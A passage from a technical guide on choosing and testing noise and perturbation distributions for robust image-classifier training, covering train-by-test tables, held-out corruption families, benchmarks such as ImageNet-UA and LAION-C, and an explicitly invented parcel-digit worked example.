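| FRPO, λ = 10 | 73.0 | 44.5 | 62.2 |
| FRPO, λ = 4 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
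| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0 | 64.5 | 62.4 |
| FRPO, λ = 1 | 73.0 | 63.1 | 62.0 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.5 | 73.4 | 53.6 | 61.8 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.2 | 73.4 | 59.3 | 61.7 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.1 | 71.6 | 54.6 | 61.7 |

With λ = 2, the model lost 8.5 points of mathematical accuracy instead of 31, and its programming improved as much as with GRPO. The best λ was ten times higher than in the safety experiments, which fits the larger spread of rewards. The dip at λ = 0.5 suggests that chance also affected the results. They are averages over three runs of the code training, which does not remove variation from the first stage.

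FRPO was also compared with sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains on damaging changes to the weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation preserved safety better than GRPO alone but less well than FRPO, though its step size was left at the default rather than tuned. The comparison does not include random weight noise, which helps models tolerate errors in analogue chips. Fine-tuning moves many weights together in directions set by the new task, so training with independent noise on each weight may not prepare a model well for it. Running the same fine-tuning tests on a noise-trained model would show whether it does, with fairly little extra work.

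## Testing the choice, with a worked example

Theory narrows the choice of Q, but only an experiment can show whether a particular Q suits a particular model. The basic tool is a table with a row for each training noise level and a column for each test noise level.

### The train-by-test table

The trainer fits one model per row and tests it in every column. Each column should use a single noise level, because a mixture can hide a failure at one level. The columns should cover clean inputs, the expected range of noise and at least one level above that range. Jacobson and colleagues' results for weight noise on CIFAR-100 have this form.

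Testing each model only at the noise level it was trained on is not enough. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford and colleagues trained ImageNet models on increasingly strong Gaussian noise. From the weakest noise to the strongest, accuracy at the training level fell from 73.9% to 54.0%, and clean accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.4%. These figures don't show whether a model trained on stronger noise would have done better at a given test level.

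In *Data Augmentation in Training CNNs*, Akbiyik (2023) trained one network on clean images and 25 on different types and strengths of noise for each of two datasets, then tested them on noisy images of each type. In the table of accuracy by training and test noise, he reads high accuracy along the diagonal, where the two match, as a sign that a network has specialised in its own noise level. If accuracy is clearly higher on the diagonal, the trainer can mix several noise levels in training.

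Small differences in the table may be due to chance, so the trainer should repeat both the training, with new random seeds, and the test, with new noise draws. With R training runs and K noise draws per run, the variance of the average accuracy is

s_run²/R + s_draw²/(RK)

where s_run is the standard deviation between training runs and s_draw the standard deviation between noise draws for one trained model. Suppose s_run is 0.8 points and s_draw is 0.3. One run tested on ten draws has a standard error of 0.81 points, while five runs tested on two draws each have a standard error of 0.37. More draws cannot make up for a single training run.

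The random draw of noise affects test results more with weight noise than with pixel noise, because a single draw of weight noise affects every test image. With pixel noise, each image gets its own draw, so much of the variation averages out over a large test set. Using the same test images and noise draws for every model makes the comparison more precise.

### Held-out families

A table of noise levels covers only one kind of perturbation. To find out how well the model performs on unfamiliar kinds, the trainer can leave a whole family, such as all blurs, out of training and test on it. Repeating this for each of five families takes five extra models, each trained on four families and tested on the fifth. The final model can then be trained on all five.

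Leaving out one member of a family is a weaker test. *BIRD* (2025), which transfers robustness from one network to another, trains the first network on the main ImageNet-C corruptions and tests the second on four others, one from each category. One of the four is speckle noise, and training already includes three other kinds of pixel noise. Mintun and colleagues consider these four corruptions too similar to the main ones to serve as a separate check.

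### Reading the results

If the best training level is at the edge of the table, as it was for the strongest test noise Jacobson and colleagues used, a level outside the table may be better. Adding rows until accuracy falls again solves this. Training levels spaced by a factor of about 1.4 are close enough to show a moderate benefit from training above the test level.

A model can have good average accuracy but do badly in the tail. If it fails only at the strongest noise levels, the trainer can make strong noise more common in training. If it fails at ordinary levels, the trainer can test the model on 100 draws per image and count the images it classifies correctly at least 99 times. CVaR training may help, as it raised this count for Robey and colleagues.

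Clean accuracy should appear beside every robust accuracy. If clean accuracy is much lower than that of a model trained without perturbations, the perturbations may be too strong, the share of clean examples too small, or the model too small to handle both clean and perturbed inputs. Raising the share of clean examples is the easiest fix to try first.

Failure on one held-out family of perturbations, such as the left-out noise in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, shows a gap in coverage that the average over families can hide. If that family occurs in use, the trainer should add it to training and hold out another. Otherwise, the trainer may accept the failure.

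### When the test resembles the training

A test corruption is not really new if a training augmentation produces similar images. From 30 candidates, Mintun and colleagues chose the ten corruptions least like ImageNet-C as a new test set, which is about as hard as ImageNet-C for a standard model. The table shows how much this matters, with the percentage error of a ResNet-50 on both sets. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of an image, and the learned noise comes from Rusak and colleagues.

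| Training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Improvement on ImageNet-C | Improvement on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Learned noise, neighbouring pixels correlated | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |

The three methods look about equally good on ImageNet-C, but AugMix kept more than half of its improvement on the new corruptions and Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth. Excluding two of the ten new corruptions, Patch Gaussian's error was 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for standard training. Robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, which supports the explanation based on similarity.

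An augmentation that only occasionally resembles a test corruption can still raise the score a lot. In another experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur. Error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was close to zero.

Tuning on the test corruptions also makes results look better than they are. Rusak and colleagues, for example, chose their noise level of 0.5 by its accuracy on ImageNet-C, then reported results on the same benchmark. Chance alone creates some bias. If ten settings are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest score will be about 0.8 points above the true value on average. Tuning may also favour settings that suit the test corruptions in particular.

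Mintun and colleagues therefore propose splitting the corruptions as one splits a dataset, with one group for choosing settings and a dissimilar group for the final test. If the trainer changes Q after looking at the final group, that group becomes part of the tuning data.

The scale of a test perturbation can also mislead. *The Vote Hides the Failure* (2026), a paper on detecting heart murmurs from sound recordings, first used salt-and-pepper noise that spanned the full range of the signal. Accuracy collapsed even with 1% of the samples corrupted. The paper attributes this to the size of the spikes rather than to fragile models, and limits them to three times the local standard deviation. Whether this limit is appropriate depends on the microphone. If real recordings contain full-scale clicks, the original test was more informative.

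### ImageNet-UA

ImageNet-UA, short for "unforeseen adversaries", tests image classifiers on attacks that they may not use in training. Each attack adjusts a distortion to do the most damage, for example by changing the brightness of individual snowflakes. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark with six attacks. A model's score on each attack is its total accuracy across six strengths, divided by the total for models trained on that attack and multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means that the model does as well as if it had trained on the attack.

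The table shows the results of worst-case training on 100 ImageNet classes at increasing perturbation limits. The limit is the most that each pixel value can change, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Training limit | Clean accuracy | Score on the training attack | Average score on held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
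| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

A limit of 4 does better on the held-out attacks than a limit of 16 and keeps nine more points of clean accuracy, but someone who tested only on the training attack would choose 16. Limiting the total length of the perturbation instead raises the held-out score to 50.7, with clean accuracy at 76.8%.

Kang and colleagues also show why a test needs to cover a wide range of attack strengths. One of their models seemed to resist an attack that warps the image, but this apparent robustness disappeared when the warping was stronger.

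In a later revision of this 2019 paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the collection to 19 attacks. Eight are for testing, and the other eleven are available for tuning, so researchers aren't tempted to tune on the test attacks. They also ran a human study to check that the attacks leave the content of the images intact. The revised score is the average accuracy under the eight test attacks. The table shows this average and the accuracy under four of the attacks, in per cent.

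| Model | Clean | Average of eight | JPEG | Warping | Coloured shapes | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50, worst-case, limit per pixel value | 54.5 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 15.6 |
| ResNet-50, worst-case, limit on total length | 56.1 | 13.9 | 39.7 | 11.9 | 0.3 | 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 39.1 | 16.1 | 4.0 |
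| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1 | 27.7 | 14.3 | 42.6 | 46.2 | 14.2 |

The two large pretrained models have the highest average accuracy under attack without giving up clean accuracy. But ConvNeXt-V2 gets every image wrong under the JPEG attack, even though its average is 19.2%. Combining methods also helped on CIFAR-10, where adding PixMix to worst-case training raised average accuracy under attack from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%.

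These attacks are harsher than a trainer needs if nobody is trying to fool the model. The same distortions can serve as held-out families when applied without the adversarial search. Kaufmann and colleagues found that accuracy on these milder distortions correlates with accuracy on ImageNet-C.

### Newer benchmarks

Web images already include most ImageNet-C corruptions, so *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six deliberately artificial distortions, such as replacing an image with a mosaic of smaller pictures or cutting it into bent vertical strips. On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from a large web dataset, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

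They also measured how much a model can gain by training on the test distortions. They fine-tuned a large vision transformer on 336,000 images with the six distortions and tested it on new images in 16 broad classes. Its average accuracy on the distortions rose from 57% to 88%. On the hardest, which covers an image with pieces of other pictures, it rose from 24.6% to 67.4%. Clean accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%, so it would not have shown that the model had trained on the test distortions.

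A good LAION-C score suggests that a model can cope with unfamiliar distortions, but it does not show whether a depot's camera will work. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead presents DeepBench, which uses a language model to pick corruptions and their settings from a list to suit a described use. This is a quick way to draft a test, but someone should compare the settings with measurements from the real device.

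### An invented example

This example and its results are invented. A depot wants a small classifier to read handwritten digits on parcels. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. Measurements show sensor noise levels of 0.05 to 0.15, and parcels tilt by up to 15 degrees. About one photograph in 200 has stronger noise, up to 0.30. Such variation is plausible because, as *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (2020) explains, noise depends on a sensor's electronics, gain and temperature.

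All errors cost about the same, so the trainer minimises the average loss. For each training image, the program does the following:

1. With probability 0.2, leave the image unchanged and skip the remaining steps.
2. Rotate it by an angle drawn uniformly between −20 and 20 degrees.
3. Draw a noise level σ = 0.10 · exp(0.5z), where z is a standard normal number.
4. Add Gaussian noise at that level to every pixel, then clip the values to the range from 0 to 1, as the camera does.

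The rotation comes first because the parcel tilts before the sensor adds noise.

**The median of 0.10** is the middle of the measured range. If ordinary levels are spread evenly over that range, their root-mean-square is 0.104. The root-mean-square for the training images, including the clean ones, is 0.115, so training is slightly noisier than ordinary use. The trainer would raise the median if a higher one did clearly better at levels 0.05 to 0.15.

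The noise is a scale mixture whose levels are lognormal with a log standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows how the spread of the levels affects the share of draws in each range.

| Log standard deviation | Below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Above 0.15 | Above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% | 90% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 71% | 21% | 1.4% |
| 0.7 | 16% | 56% | 28% | 5.8% |

At 0.3, the model would almost never train on noise above 0.30. At 0.7, nearly half of the draws would fall outside the expected range. A value of 0.5 is a compromise, and the trainer would increase it if accuracy were good at ordinary noise levels but poor at 0.30. At 0.5, only about one draw in 6,000 exceeds 0.60, so the distribution does not need a cap.

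The trainer would use rotations of up to 20 degrees, five more than the measured limit of 15. The extra five degrees allow for a slightly wrong measurement and give the model examples on both sides of the limit. Rotating a digit by 20 degrees is too little to make a 6 look like a 9, even in slanted handwriting. The trainer would test at fixed angles and widen the range if accuracy at 15 degrees were clearly lower than at 5. If training on rotations lowered accuracy on upright digits without helping at 15 degrees, a narrower range would be better.

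**The trainer leaves a fifth of the examples clean.** The lognormal almost never produces a level near zero, so without them the model would rarely train on a clean image. Leaving half clean might work as well. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) varied the share of noisy CIFAR-10 training images from 0 to 100%, with ten runs per setting. Making 10% of them noisy gave much of the benefit on noisy test images. But the depot's camera always adds some noise, which favours a smaller clean share. The trainer would increase the clean share if clean accuracy fell noticeably.

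The density ratio gives a first check on coverage. If noise levels and tilts in ordinary use are spread evenly over their ranges, the ratio never exceeds 4.4, so an error rate of 1% on new images drawn from Q guarantees at most 4.4% in ordinary use. For photographs with noise levels spread evenly from 0.15 to 0.30, the ratio reaches 47, so only a test can show how accurate the model is on them.

The trainer next compares training at four median noise levels with training on no noise. Each option uses the same rotations and gets five training runs. Low contrast is the perturbation family held out of training. The table gives the invented accuracies in per cent. The noisy test images are also tilted at random by up to 15 degrees.

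| Median training level | Clean | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 98.9 | 97.2 | 91.0 | 79.5 | 38.0 | 94.1 |
| 0.07 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 95.2 | 78.1 | 92.6 |
| 0.10 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 97.7 | 96.1 | 84.0 | 91.8 |
| 0.14 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 96.3 | 87.2 | 90.7 |
| 0.20 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 88.9 | 88.9 |

Suppose the standard deviation between training runs is 0.3 points, so the difference between two rows has a standard error of about 0.2. The medians 0.10 and 0.14 are then practically tied at ordinary noise levels. At level 0.30, the higher median is 3.2 points better. But even if every strong-noise photograph were that noisy, switching to 0.14 would prevent fewer than two errors per 10,000 parcels, so the trainer keeps 0.10. If misreading those parcels had especially serious consequences, 0.14 would be the better choice.

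Noise training lowered accuracy on the held-out family, low-contrast images, from 94.1% to 91.8%. Gaussian noise had a similar effect in experiments by Yin and colleagues. If parts of the depot are dim, the trainer should add contrast changes to training, repeat the comparison and hold out another family, such as motion blur, for the final test.

The last check uses labelled depot photographs that the trainer has not used for any earlier decision. With 1,000 of them and an accuracy near 97%, the margin of error is about one percentage point. If accuracy is well below the simulated accuracy, the description of the noise is probably wrong. For example, neighbouring pixels may share errors, or the camera may compress its files. The trainer should then measure the noise again before adjusting its level.

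Only about five of those 1,000 photographs would have strong noise, so the trainer has to collect more of them separately. Measuring an accuracy near 84% to within five points takes about 200 photographs with strong noise, which means searching through about 40,000 photographs.
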